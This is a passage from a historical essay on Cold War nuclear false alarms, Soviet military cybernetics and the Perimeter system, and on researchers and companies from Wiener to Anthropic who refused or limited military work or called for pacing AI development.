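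The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory on nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and came to agree with much of it. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he thought the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thought officials had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof, and that by blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator, they avoided asking what was wrong with its design.

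The June 1980 alarm fits Perrow's theory well. NORAD sent the line-check message as a safety measure, and without it the chip would have had no zeros to change. The 1961 failure also fits, because the backup lines had created a false sense of security.

Hart and Goldwater took the opposite view, that in a real sense "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the false data from the electronics and prevented any irrevocable step. They thought it was prudent to start the bombers' engines, because a bomber on the ground cannot survive an attack. But they also noticed confusion after the officers had recognized the error, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with false data. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that more false alerts were likely and that the country had to rely on the human part of the system.

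Perrow explains why the alarms kept coming, and the senators explain why none of them led to war. Both explanations can be right, but Perrow and the senators differ over whether human judgment would hold in worse conditions. The incidents suggest some of what that judgment depends on. In every case people had information that did not come through the faulty part: the missing impact predictions in 1960, the intelligence reports in 1961, and the satellites and radars in 1979 and 1980. They also had bombers that could wait on a runway or turn back, so the complex warning system was only loosely coupled to the decision to attack. Launch on warning couples the two much more tightly. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought the older safeguards weakened after the military put launch under attack into its war plans.

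Soviet judgment mattered too. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own, as in the spiral Schelling described. A Pentagon official could only answer, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

Scholars still disagree about how close these incidents came to war. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) list 60 historical incidents, including the bombing of Japan, but decline to estimate how close each one came. They contrast a 2014 study by Lewis and colleagues, which found that many incidents came quite close, with a 2017 paper by Tertrais, which found that none had done so since the Second World War.

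Counting incidents cannot settle this, for the same reason that Iklé drew little comfort from a clean accident record. If each of the 59 others had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear war, the world would get through all of them 94 percent of the time. With a 1 in 100 chance, that falls to 55 percent, and with a 1 in 20 chance, to 5 percent. The sample is also biased, because a full nuclear war might have left no historians to record the alarm that caused it.

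Close calls are more useful for showing how things go wrong. In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett argues that researchers can trace the steps of each incident and compare cases that came close to disaster with those that did not. Bennett also thinks a fuller list of incidents could help set a lower limit on the risk, since organizations have strong incentives to hide them and the public list is certainly incomplete. False warnings during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, some involving NORAD, stayed almost unknown for many years. The military kept the November 1961 alarm secret for four months. Fryklund reported that this was partly because officials feared people would think an error had brought the country to the brink of war.

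## Soviet military cybernetics

Almost all the conclusions about fast machines described so far came from the United States. Some may have followed from the technology, since any country that depends on radar and missiles has to cope with false alarms and short warning. Others may have followed from American institutions, such as an Air Force that resisted locks on its weapons. The Soviet Union had similar weapons but very different institutions, so a conclusion that both countries reached is more likely to have come from the technology.

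Soviet specialists studied American work closely, which complicates comparing the two countries. *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) cites a former Soviet intelligence officer who said he had obtained over 20,000 pages of classified American documents between 1942 and 1946, some of them about radar and computers. Western computer books usually came out in Russian within two years. Soviet engineers whose designs resembled American ones may have faced the same problem, or they may have read about the American solution.

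### The campaign against cybernetics

A 1949 directive ordered Soviet journalists to step up anti-American propaganda, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*. The journalist Boris Agapov targeted a Time cover that showed a computer in military uniform. He attacked Wiener's ideas by paraphrasing the magazine, without reading *Cybernetics*. *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters, 2012) recounts that research libraries withdrew the book from regular circulation after his article appeared in 1950. By 1954 a standard dictionary of philosophy was calling cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience".

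Soviet critics accused American capitalists of wanting to replace striking workers with obedient machines, and soldiers who had consciences with "indifferent metallic monsters". Gerovitch points out in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) that these critics called cybernetics both a sham and an effective way to build weapons. The charge about soldiers was worth taking seriously, but the critics aimed it only at the United States, while the Soviet military was secretly developing computers too.

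Peters found no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign against cybernetics, and thinks the campaigners were more hostile to America than to cybernetics itself. They did not object to computers as calculators. Soviet engineers protected their work by avoiding any comparison between machines and brains. They replaced "computer memory" with "storage", and an editor changed the title of Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" to "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". In a secret 1952 report, two leading specialists called the comparison with the brain "totally absurd". They then asked for urgent help, because the Americans had 11 large digital computers running while the Soviet Union had three under construction.

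This caution came from Soviet politics rather than from the machines themselves. Wiener and Samuel could debate in *Science* whether a learning program might escape its makers' control, but a Soviet engineer who raised the question in 1952 would have risked his career.

### How military specialists reversed it

Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found *Cybernetics* in the secret library of a computer design bureau in about 1952. He decided it was serious science and took it to his former teacher, the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov. They recruited Sergei Sobolev, a deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, whose work on the Soviet bomb made him hard to attack. Party officials agreed that the policy on cybernetics had to change but wanted public lectures first. In 1955, after about two years of lectures, the three men published a defense of cybernetics in *Voprosy filosofii*, a philosophy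 journal that had printed attacks on it.

They presented Wiener as a critic of capitalism and quoted only one passage from him, his statement that information is neither matter nor energy. They centered their version of cybernetics on the computer, whereas Wiener had started from self-correcting devices such as the ship's steering engine.

Axel Berg, an admiral and radar engineer, supported cybernetics from inside the government. As a deputy defense minister, he asked Kitov for a report on Western computing, and the ministry then set up three computing centers. Berg later chaired the Academy of Sciences' council on cybernetics. In 1961 the Communist Party's new program listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. In 1962 Berg promised that machines would "solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control".

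In under ten years, Soviet cybernetics had gone from being dismissed as a fraud to being promoted as a cure for the economy. Neither view gave people much reason to consider Wiener's problem of a machine given the wrong purpose, which a national planning computer would have raised on a far larger scale than a bottle factory.

### Kitov's network

Kitov had founded the defense ministry's Computer Center No. 1 in 1954 and was its deputy director for science. In January 1959 he wrote to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, proposing that computers take over much of the management of the economy. According to *The Unified State Network of Computing Centers*, a tribute to Kitov on computer-museum.ru, the letter encouraged computer production, but the leadership ignored its main idea.

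That autumn he sent a second letter with a fuller plan, later known as the Red Book. He wanted to connect all the country's computers in one network with thousands of centers. In peacetime they would work mainly on the economy, and in an emergency they would switch to military tasks. In a lecture for Serious Science, Gerovitch describes the network as underground and explains that the military would not need all its computing power in peacetime.

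Suppose, for illustration, that the armed forces need 100 computers in a war but only 30 in peacetime. Sharing would give economic planners 70 machines at little extra cost, but they would lose all 70 on the day war broke out, just when they had to reorganize the economy. Military computers had also been busy in the 1950s. In December 1955 the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, whose group worked on bombs and missiles, complained that 140 hours of computer time for the month was not enough. He wanted at least 50 hours a week, or about 220 for the month.

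The Red Book also criticized the defense ministry for adopting computers too slowly, and the Party's Central Committee sent it to the ministry for review. Vladimir Isaev, who worked for Kitov and attended the hearings, describes them in *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*, on computer-museum.ru. The commission had about 30 members, all generals and officers from the ministry. Its chairman, the war hero Marshal Rokossovsky, never came. Members read out fragments of the report and attacked them, but would not let the audience read all of it. They accused Kitov of careerism, of disgracing the ministry's leaders and of leaving no place for the Party's "ruling role".

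Kitov recalled that the commission called his plan irrational because it mixed military and civilian tasks. He suspected that officials were really afraid of losing their jobs to computers. In 1960 the Party expelled him and the ministry dismissed him from the computer center, and he soon had to leave the army. He then designed a management system for the radio industry that became the model for nine defense-industry ministries, and later worked on medical computing.

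Nearly all of this comes from Kitov and colleagues who admired him, so it may be unfair to the commission. Keeping secret military work off shared machines was a reasonable aim. But money and rank may have mattered too. In the mid-1960s a group of economists asked the defense ministry to open its new network to civilian use. Baltic Worlds, citing a memoir by one of the economists, reports that the ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while they got nothing, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

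Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, argues that rivalry between self-interested institutions defeated this and later Soviet plans for a national network. He attributes the success of the American ARPANET, which began running in 1969, to well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers. Kitov's case fits this explanation, since none of the recorded objections was that a computer might make a terrible mistake. But computers were also scarce (all of Lithuania had nine in 1968), which would have been a serious obstacle even if the ministries had cooperated.

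### The American "cybernetics gap"

American intelligence analysts mistook the publications of Soviet cybernetics enthusiasts for government policy. The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. In August 1961, the agency's senior research staff reported that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole".

On October 15, 1962, John Ford, who led the CIA's work on Soviet cybernetics, was briefing Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials on it at Defense Secretary McNamara's house when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy, warning that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries. He concluded that "we are finished" if the United States went on neglecting cybernetics.

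President Kennedy had his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, assemble a panel of experts. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than what American corporations were already doing between them. Another, the artificial intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon, recalled that the panel dismissed the CIA's document as a "fairy story". The panel stopped meeting after Kennedy's assassination, but the CIA kept issuing warnings. Baltic Worlds compares several of them with what the Soviets actually had.

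| Date of CIA report | What analysts reported | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Architects were planning the center of a national information system on a chosen site in Moscow. | The institute developing the idea worked in a few rooms, and its building was not finished until the mid-1970s. |
| 1965 | Regional links between computer centers would be ready by 1967. | The institute got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local high school. |
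| 1966 | The country had 350 computer centers that might join the network. | Most centers had a single machine and no connection to any other. |

By the time of Ford's briefing, the defense ministry had already dismissed Colonel Kitov, who had proposed the network. Kitov had complained that the Soviet Union was behind the United States. Specialists in both countries were therefore telling their governments that the other side was ahead and that the remedy was to spend more on computers. Simon joked that the panel had been too honest, because confirming the threat would have brought American artificial intelligence research all the money it could use.

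Licklider's office at ARPA gave that research a great deal of money anyway. Gerovitch argues that the scare drew American science administrators' attention to how people work with computers, but also made the word "cybernetics" politically suspect. This is plausible, because Licklider was close to Wiesner and to two members of the panel. But Licklider had published his plan for a partnership between people and computers in 1960, so the scare can't have given him the idea.

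### Soviet officers and the order to launch

There is much less evidence on whether Soviet officers would have let a machine decide to attack. In *The Interrupted Flight*, Meshcheriakov recalls simulating tank battles at Computer Center No. 1 in the late 1950s, with no earlier models to work from. The center also designed a fast computer, the M-100, to process signals from air-defense radars, and one of the engineers behind an early Moscow computer joined a project to build a Soviet counterpart of SAGE. These machines did much the same jobs as American ones. None of the engineers describes giving a computer authority to fire, but they were writing about their own projects, and the files on nuclear command remain mostly closed.

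The evidence on political control comes largely from the Cuban missile crisis and from interviews after the Cold War. On October 27, 1962, Moscow cabled its commander in Cuba that he must not use nuclear weapons without its approval. In the early 1990s, John Hines and colleagues interviewed retired Soviet officials for the Pentagon. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, described a 1972 exercise in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale and repeatedly asked his defense minister whether it was safe. Neither account suggests that Soviet leaders were eager to let officers or machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

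In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system falsely indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. American officers had reasoned similarly in June 1980, when the pattern on their screens made no sense as an attack. The need for a person who can doubt the equipment therefore seems to come from the technology rather than from American habits.

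### Perimeter

Perimeter, which went into service in 1985, was meant to get a launch order to Soviet missiles after an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. Its rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the order as they flew. The United States had rockets for the same purpose from the 1960s until 1991, but Perimeter also had sensors to detect an attack.

Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, explained it to Wired magazine in 2009:

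1. During a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. The sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find any, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links still work and no further signs of attack appear for a set time, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who make the decision.

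The journalist David Hoffman likewise writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, but he relied partly on Yarynich, so their accounts aren't independent. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines's team that engineers had designed an automatic trigger but the military leadership turned it down. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, contradicted them, saying that once somebody had activated the system in a crisis, it would launch the missiles automatically if it detected light, radioactivity and a pressure wave, even if every commander was dead.

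Yarynich's account is the most detailed, and Surikov's supports it, so people probably did remain part of the launch process. Korobushin may have been describing the rejected design. But the officers in the bunker might have had little choice. They would have been cut off from their superiors and dependent on the system's own sensors, without the separate sources that let American officers recognize false alarms. If their instructions were to launch whenever the conditions were met, they would have added little to an automatic trigger except the chance of one of them refusing.

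Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the warning proved true. American strategists made the same case for weapons that could survive an attack. Yarynich's argument also explains why the Soviets could keep the system secret, since Perimeter, unlike Kahn's Doomsday Machine, could reassure its owners without frightening anyone.

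The American and Soviet governments both had to plan for the death of the leaders who could order a nuclear strike, and both arranged for that authority to pass to others. Eisenhower let commanders judge whether the conditions for using it had been met. In Yarynich's account, the Soviets had equipment check the conditions before any officer in the bunker received the authority. Nuclear weapons created the problem for both governments, but each one's choice of whom or what to trust with it seems to have depended on its institutions.

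## Researchers who refused, from 1947 to 2026

The officers in Perimeter's bunker could at least have refused to launch. Some American researchers refused much earlier, when a weapon was still a contract or a set of drawings. Researchers who object can withhold knowledge or quit, but someone else may then do the work. Employees can also press their company to set limits, but its competitors remain free to take the work. Or they can ask the government to slow everyone down, which works only if the government agrees.

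### Wiener's letter to a missile engineer

A researcher working on controlled missiles asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written during World War II for the National Defense Research Committee, a government body that organized weapons research. Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener’s politics and the history of cybernetics*, identifies the researcher as an engineer at Boeing. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his answer in January 1947.

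Scientists customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki this was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought that anyone who spread knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. The scientists who built the atomic bomb had, in his view, given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect Americans.

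Wiener disliked secrecy too. Wartime rules had kept scientists on the same project from talking to each other, and he thought that continuing them in peacetime would make scientists irresponsible and eventually end science. He admitted that he was now censoring his own ideas, but wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

Norbert Wiener withheld very little when he refused to send a Boeing engineer his paper. He told the engineer to request it from the government, which owned it, and conceded that the man could get it with enough effort, so his protest was only "pro forma". The paper was probably his wartime report on prediction, in which case Boeing could buy it as a book from 1949. His promise about future work was more serious, as he did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

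Wiener was wrong about what missiles were for. In his memoir, *In War and Peace*, Guy Stever (2002), an engineer who helped run a missile project at MIT, writes that the Navy was paying for one missile that ships or ground crews could fire at aircraft, and for another, at MIT, that aircraft could fire at each other. Boeing's main missile project was also an antiaircraft weapon, and it later led to the Bomarc. The Boeing engineer may therefore have wanted Wiener's mathematics for shooting down aircraft, which is what Wiener had developed it for. Wiener's description fits a long-range missile with a nuclear warhead much better, but nobody had one yet.

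That month Wiener also made national news by canceling a talk at a symposium on high-speed calculating machines because the military was paying for it, according to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*. Strand places the symposium at MIT, but it was almost certainly the one at Harvard described in *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947). Harvard and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance sponsored that meeting, which ran from January 7 to 10 and drew 336 people, including Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Howard Campaigne. Neither the program nor the list of participants includes Wiener. In the last session, one of his MIT colleagues gave a talk on publication, classification and patents.

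### Ridenour, Fenwick and von Neumann

The physicist Louis Ridenour, who had worked on radar at MIT during the war, answered Wiener in an exchange in The American Scholar that spring. Ridenour argued that nobody can tell in advance how people will use a scientific result, and that scientists have the same responsibility for war as other citizens. Albert Einstein sided with Wiener and wanted other leading scientists to follow Wiener's example. The argument continued in the August issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists with Ridenour and Einstein's *Military support of American science, a danger?* (1947). In the same issue, Wiener wrote that the armed services were not fit to hand out money for education and science.

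Ridenour's point about foresight is a good defense of basic research but a much weaker answer to Wiener's letter. The engineer had told Wiener that he was working on missiles, so Wiener did not have to predict anything.

The left-wing critic James Fenwick wrote about the letter in Labor Action, a Trotskyist newspaper. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, called it the credo of an honest and courageous man, at a time when most intellectuals were showing cowardice or confusion. A week later, in the second part of his article, Fenwick explained why he thought it would accomplish little:

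1. Any new result might turn out to have a military use, so a scientist who suppresses some results for this reason ought to suppress them all.
2. Wiener objected to missiles that kill civilians, but bombers had already burned whole cities in what people now considered normal warfare.
3. Wiener blamed the military for misusing science, when it was scientists, Einstein among them, who had urged the government to study the atomic bomb.
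4. Research now needed money and equipment that only big business or the government could provide. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had received over $200 million in wartime research contracts.

Fenwick overstated the first point. A scientist can refuse requests that are plainly about weapons and accept some risk with the rest, as a shopkeeper can refuse to sell a knife to a man shouting threats. The third point is fair but does not show that scientists should keep helping. The fourth is the strongest objection to refusing, because it means the military could do without any one scientist. Fenwick called the refusal a "brave but utopian gesture" and thought only socialism would solve the problem.

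John von Neumann accepted government money for his research after the war and Wiener did not, the physicist Freeman Dyson writes in *Norbert Wiener* (The New York Review of Books). The two saw little of each other afterward but kept their mutual respect. When von Neumann began building a computer in Princeton in 1946, he took Wiener's advice and hired Julian Bigelow, Wiener's partner on the antiaircraft predictor, as chief engineer. The Army helped pay for the computer, and one of the machine's first big jobs was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. By recommending Bigelow, Wiener helped a military project more than he could have by mailing a paper to Boeing.

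Von Neumann gained influence by staying. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), Wiesner recalled that von Neumann's committee on missiles disliked the existing American designs and began working out alternatives. Von Neumann used his position to speed up the program, whereas people who defend working from the inside often hope to restrain one. Wiesner, who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, is a better example for their argument.

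### What the refusal changed

Missile work at MIT continued. The Navy's Meteor project there had started in December 1945. It offered equipment, supplies and pay for research assistants to professors whose work suited its needs, and Stever recalls an excellent response. It also helped MIT get a supersonic wind tunnel, which opened in 1949. The symposium's list of government computers also includes MIT's Whirlwind, which the Navy then planned to use in a large guided-missile simulator.

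Budget cuts slowed American missile development far more than Wiener did. According to Stever, defense spending fell from $81.5 billion in 1945 to $13.1 billion in 1947. The Army Air Forces had 28 missile programs in 1946 and canceled half of them the next year. Cuts to the missile budget also ended Meteor, except for some work on components.

A refusal stops a project only if nobody else can and will do the work. Suppose ten people have the necessary knowledge, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is

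0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

If 50 people have the knowledge and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing to use it, the chance that all of them refuse is about 0.5 percent. By 1947 many engineers understood feedback and prediction well enough to design a missile's controls, and most of them were willing to do so.

According to Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, so many laboratories depended on defense money that if many scientists had refused military work, they would have had to leave science altogether. Wiener could refuse more easily than a young experimental physicist because he had tenure and worked mostly with pencil and paper.

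Wiener's refusal still hurt him professionally. He turned down research money from the Defense Department, while cybernetics, the field he had named, was based in the United States at two military-funded laboratories, one of them at MIT. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) reports that MIT chose Wiesner over Wiener to lead its work on cybernetics. Triclot adds that Wiener largely gave up computer research, where most of the money was military, and worked on artificial limbs and other aids for disabled people.

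The letter had more effect on what scientists talked about. Strand writes that it made a big impression at General Electric's laboratory in Schenectady, where researchers argued about whether to censor themselves. Kurt Vonnegut worked for the company, and his brother Bernard was a scientist there whose research on cloud seeding interested the military. Vonnegut then wrote a story about Professor Barnhouse, who can destroy weapons with his mind and goes into hiding so that the generals cannot use him. Barnhouse succeeds because nobody can replace him, which is rarely true of real scientists.

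### From withholding to warning

Wiener soon came to doubt that withholding knowledge would work. In a passage of *Cybernetics* written in 1947, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he argued that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, and that if the careful ones kept quiet, they would leave the field to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He recommended that scientists explain the work to the wider public and stick to subjects far from war and exploitation, such as physiology.

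Triclot finds a tension here that Wiener never fully resolved. An inventor who feels responsible for an invention wants to control it, but keeping it secret achieves nothing if other people are about to make the same discovery. Wiener responded by publicizing the general ideas and refusing particular requests. In a November 1948 essay that Strand quotes, he wrote that scientists were turning into "morally irresponsible" stooges in a science factory even faster than he had expected. He still saw no reason to give his results to an army officer or a corporation's "kept scientist" who he expected would misuse them.

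Wiener chose to warn the labor unions about automation because he needed an audience that could act. He had already talked to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation. They were sympathetic but told him that union officials knew about wages and shop disputes and were not ready for larger questions. On August 13, 1949, he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the automobile workers' union. Wiener (1949), in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, warned that computers would soon run assembly lines and put large numbers of people out of work. He had turned down an industrial company that asked for his advice on such machines.

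Wiener offered to support Reuther's union without pay, whether it got into the business first and kept the profits for workers or tried to suppress the machines. The second option is surprising because Wiener had recently written that suppression was impossible. He may have thought that a union with hundreds of thousands of members could do what a few scientists could not. Reuther was interested, and the two men wrote to each other for several years. They considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and union leaders but never did.

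### A society and a committee

In 1949 Victor Paschkis, a Quaker and an engineer at Columbia University, founded the Society for Social Responsibility in Science for people who wanted to refuse as a group. Members were supposed to judge the likely consequences of their work and stay out of projects they thought destructive. The society also tried to help them find civilian jobs, which addressed the problem that Dissent described. Einstein joined, but the society stayed small, and weapons laboratories had no trouble hiring.

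Edmund Berkeley wanted the whole computing profession to face the question. He had worked on computers at Harvard as a naval officer, and he attended the 1947 symposium that Wiener avoided. Later that year he helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for American computer specialists. In 1958 he began a debate on the question in *Computers and Automation*, a magazine he edited. About half of the readers who responded thought the question was none of their concern.

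Longo (2013), in *On the Procrustean Bed*, retells a parable that Berkeley published that May under a pseudonym. A stranger hires a locksmith to open a safe, blindfolds him on the way, and will not tell him who owns it. The locksmith reasons that if he refuses, the stranger will find somebody else. He opens the safe after several years, and later reads in a newspaper that it held a mechanism for guiding weapons to any person or city in the world. The stranger is now giving orders to everyone. Berkeley argued that a locksmith has a duty to find out whether a customer has any right to the safe, and that he should ask more carefully the more valuable the contents are.

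The parable answers the excuse that somebody else would do the job. Even if that is true, the locksmith is responsible for what he does. But the stranger in the parable is a criminal, while most of Berkeley's readers worked for an elected government that they trusted more than its enemies.

In June 1958 the ACM's council agreed to set up a committee on the social responsibilities of computer people. Its chairman, Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania, at first thought the association's function was purely scientific. Arvid Jacobson of Wayne State University thought loyalty to one's own country came first. Berkeley wanted to apply the principles of the Nuremberg trials, where Allied judges had rejected obedience to orders as a defense for war crimes. The fourth member, Melvin Shader, worked for IBM.

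Their report, which Computers and Automation (1959) printed in February, was surprisingly firm considering how much they disagreed. They wrote that a computer specialist must not accept an employer's orders without considering whether the orders are moral. Someone who disagrees with an order "must either argue the point or resign or both". They said it would be wrong, for example, to help apply computers to "the extermination of millions of people".

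They gave an example of an obviously undesirable use of computers by quoting a warning from William Pickering, whose Jet Propulsion Laboratory had designed missiles for the Army. Pickering expected a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer to decide to destroy an enemy country. By the time a human observer called out "Stop, let me check the calculations", the launching site would already be gone. A year later, Wiener gave his own version of the problem that machines can act too quickly for people to stop them.

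The committee did not say whether programming SAGE or a missile's guidance system was wrong. It admitted that many uses of computers were hard to classify, and its clearest example was a use that hardly anyone would defend. The council put off a decision in December because its members had not had time to read the report. In March 1959 it accepted the report, voted down a motion to disband the committee, and kept the committee on standby. Berkeley, who was not a neutral reporter, treated this as a success in the May issue of Computers and Automation (1959).

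In 1972 the ACM invited Berkeley to speak at its 25th anniversary dinner. He told the members who worked on weapons to quit their jobs and accused Honeywell of "atrocity engineering" for designing antipersonnel bombs. The computing pioneer Grace Hopper, who had worked with him at Harvard during the war, led a walkout.

### Experts who said it would not work

Around 1969 another group of computer specialists objected on technical grounds to Safeguard, the government's planned system of radars and missiles for shooting down incoming warheads. Computer Professionals Against ABM (antiballistic missile), organized by the programmer and textbook author Daniel McCracken, argued that nobody could make the system's computers reliable enough. Safeguard would have to work the first time it faced a real attack, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Licklider made a similar case in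 an essay that year.

This argument could persuade people who had no moral objection to weapons. It nearly succeeded in August 1969, when Safeguard survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems in 1972, and the Army shut down the one completed Safeguard site in 1976, within months of its opening. The programmers were one of many groups opposed, so it is hard to say how much they contributed.

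The same problem arose again with President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars. In 1985 the program appointed David Parnas, a leading software engineer, to a panel on computing for battle management that paid him $1,000 a day. He resigned within weeks, on June 28, and sent the organizers a set of short essays explaining why. American Scientist published them that fall.

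Parnas was not a pacifist and had worked for years on software for the Navy's aircraft. He argued that the country could never trust the software for this system:

1. The programmers could not know in advance exactly what weapons and decoys an enemy would use.
2. They could not test the program in realistic conditions before a war.
3. Large programs usually become reliable only after people have used them and fixed the errors, and a missile attack would be over before anyone could fix anything.
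4. If American leaders could not trust the system, they would not give up their own missiles. Soviet leaders would have to assume that it might work, and would build more missiles to overcome it.

Some of Parnas's colleagues replied that the money would at least pay for useful research. He thought it was dishonest to take money for a goal one believed impossible. Most of the panel stayed, and in December it reported that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into parts that could work independently. The program continued into the 1990s but never built the shield that Reagan had described.

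Parnas's resignation gave the public information, whereas Wiener had tried to keep information from an engineer. The panel could replace Parnas, but anyone defending the program still had to answer his essays. Giving up $1,000 a day made it easier to believe that he meant his reasons, though it didn't make them any sounder. The weakness of refusing on technical grounds is that the objection disappears if engineers solve the problem, and people who also had moral reasons will then regret not stating them.

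### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's contract for Project Maven, a Defense Department program that used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video. They also asked him to promise that Google would never build technology for war. The New York Times published the letter in April, and about a dozen employees resigned in the following weeks.

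In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The protesters had far more leverage than Wiener had over Boeing, because skilled AI researchers were scarce, Google's competitors wanted to hire them, and the contract was tiny compared with the company's other business.

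Other companies, including Palantir, took over Google's work on Maven, and the Pentagon expanded the program. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, arguing that companies in democratic countries should work with governments on national security. The employees had changed what Google did for about seven years, but they probably delayed the military very little.

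### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The 2026 dispute was between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In July 2025 the department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Pentagon officials later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

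Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in a public statement on February 26, 2026. He was willing to support most military uses and thought autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defense. But he considered current models too unreliable for such weapons, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. His objection to autonomous weapons was therefore closer to Parnas's than to Wiener's.

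The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

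Pentagon officials argued that elected leaders and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. The argument is serious because nobody votes for the management of an AI company. The military had earlier worried that coded locks might stop a valid order, and a contractor's restrictions might do the same. But a company that must accept the customer's terms or be punished has no real power to refuse, and the law often lags behind what a new technology can do. The government could have bought from another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk.

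A company's limits cover everyone who works there, so a willing employee cannot authorize a forbidden use. These limits are also easier to enforce than one researcher's refusal to share information, because the company controls the model. But a competitor can accept terms the company rejected, and a company can abandon its limits, as Google did.

### Asking the government to slow everyone

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development once AI systems do much of it themselves. Unlike Wiener and Parnas, who each gave something up alone, the signers did not have to resign or withhold anything, and they asked for rules that would also apply to whoever might replace them.

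The signers could expect to achieve more if the government listened, and almost nothing if it did not. Signing also required less sacrifice than resigning, so a signature is weaker evidence of how strongly someone feels. But 1,100 people who know the technology firsthand are hard to dismiss as uninformed.

Amodei went into more detail in his November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He opposed a general pause but wanted a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. He also proposed that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people could study the model before it influenced its successor. Wiener had feared that people would not have this kind of time.

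Anthropic also slowed itself down a little. Amodei announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller experiments continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Six weeks is 42 days, so on this estimate

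2 / 42 ≈ 5 percent and 3 / 42 ≈ 7 percent,

which means that more than nine tenths of the delay would make no difference to when the danger arrived. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but a company that stops alone has the same problem as Wiener. The others keep working.

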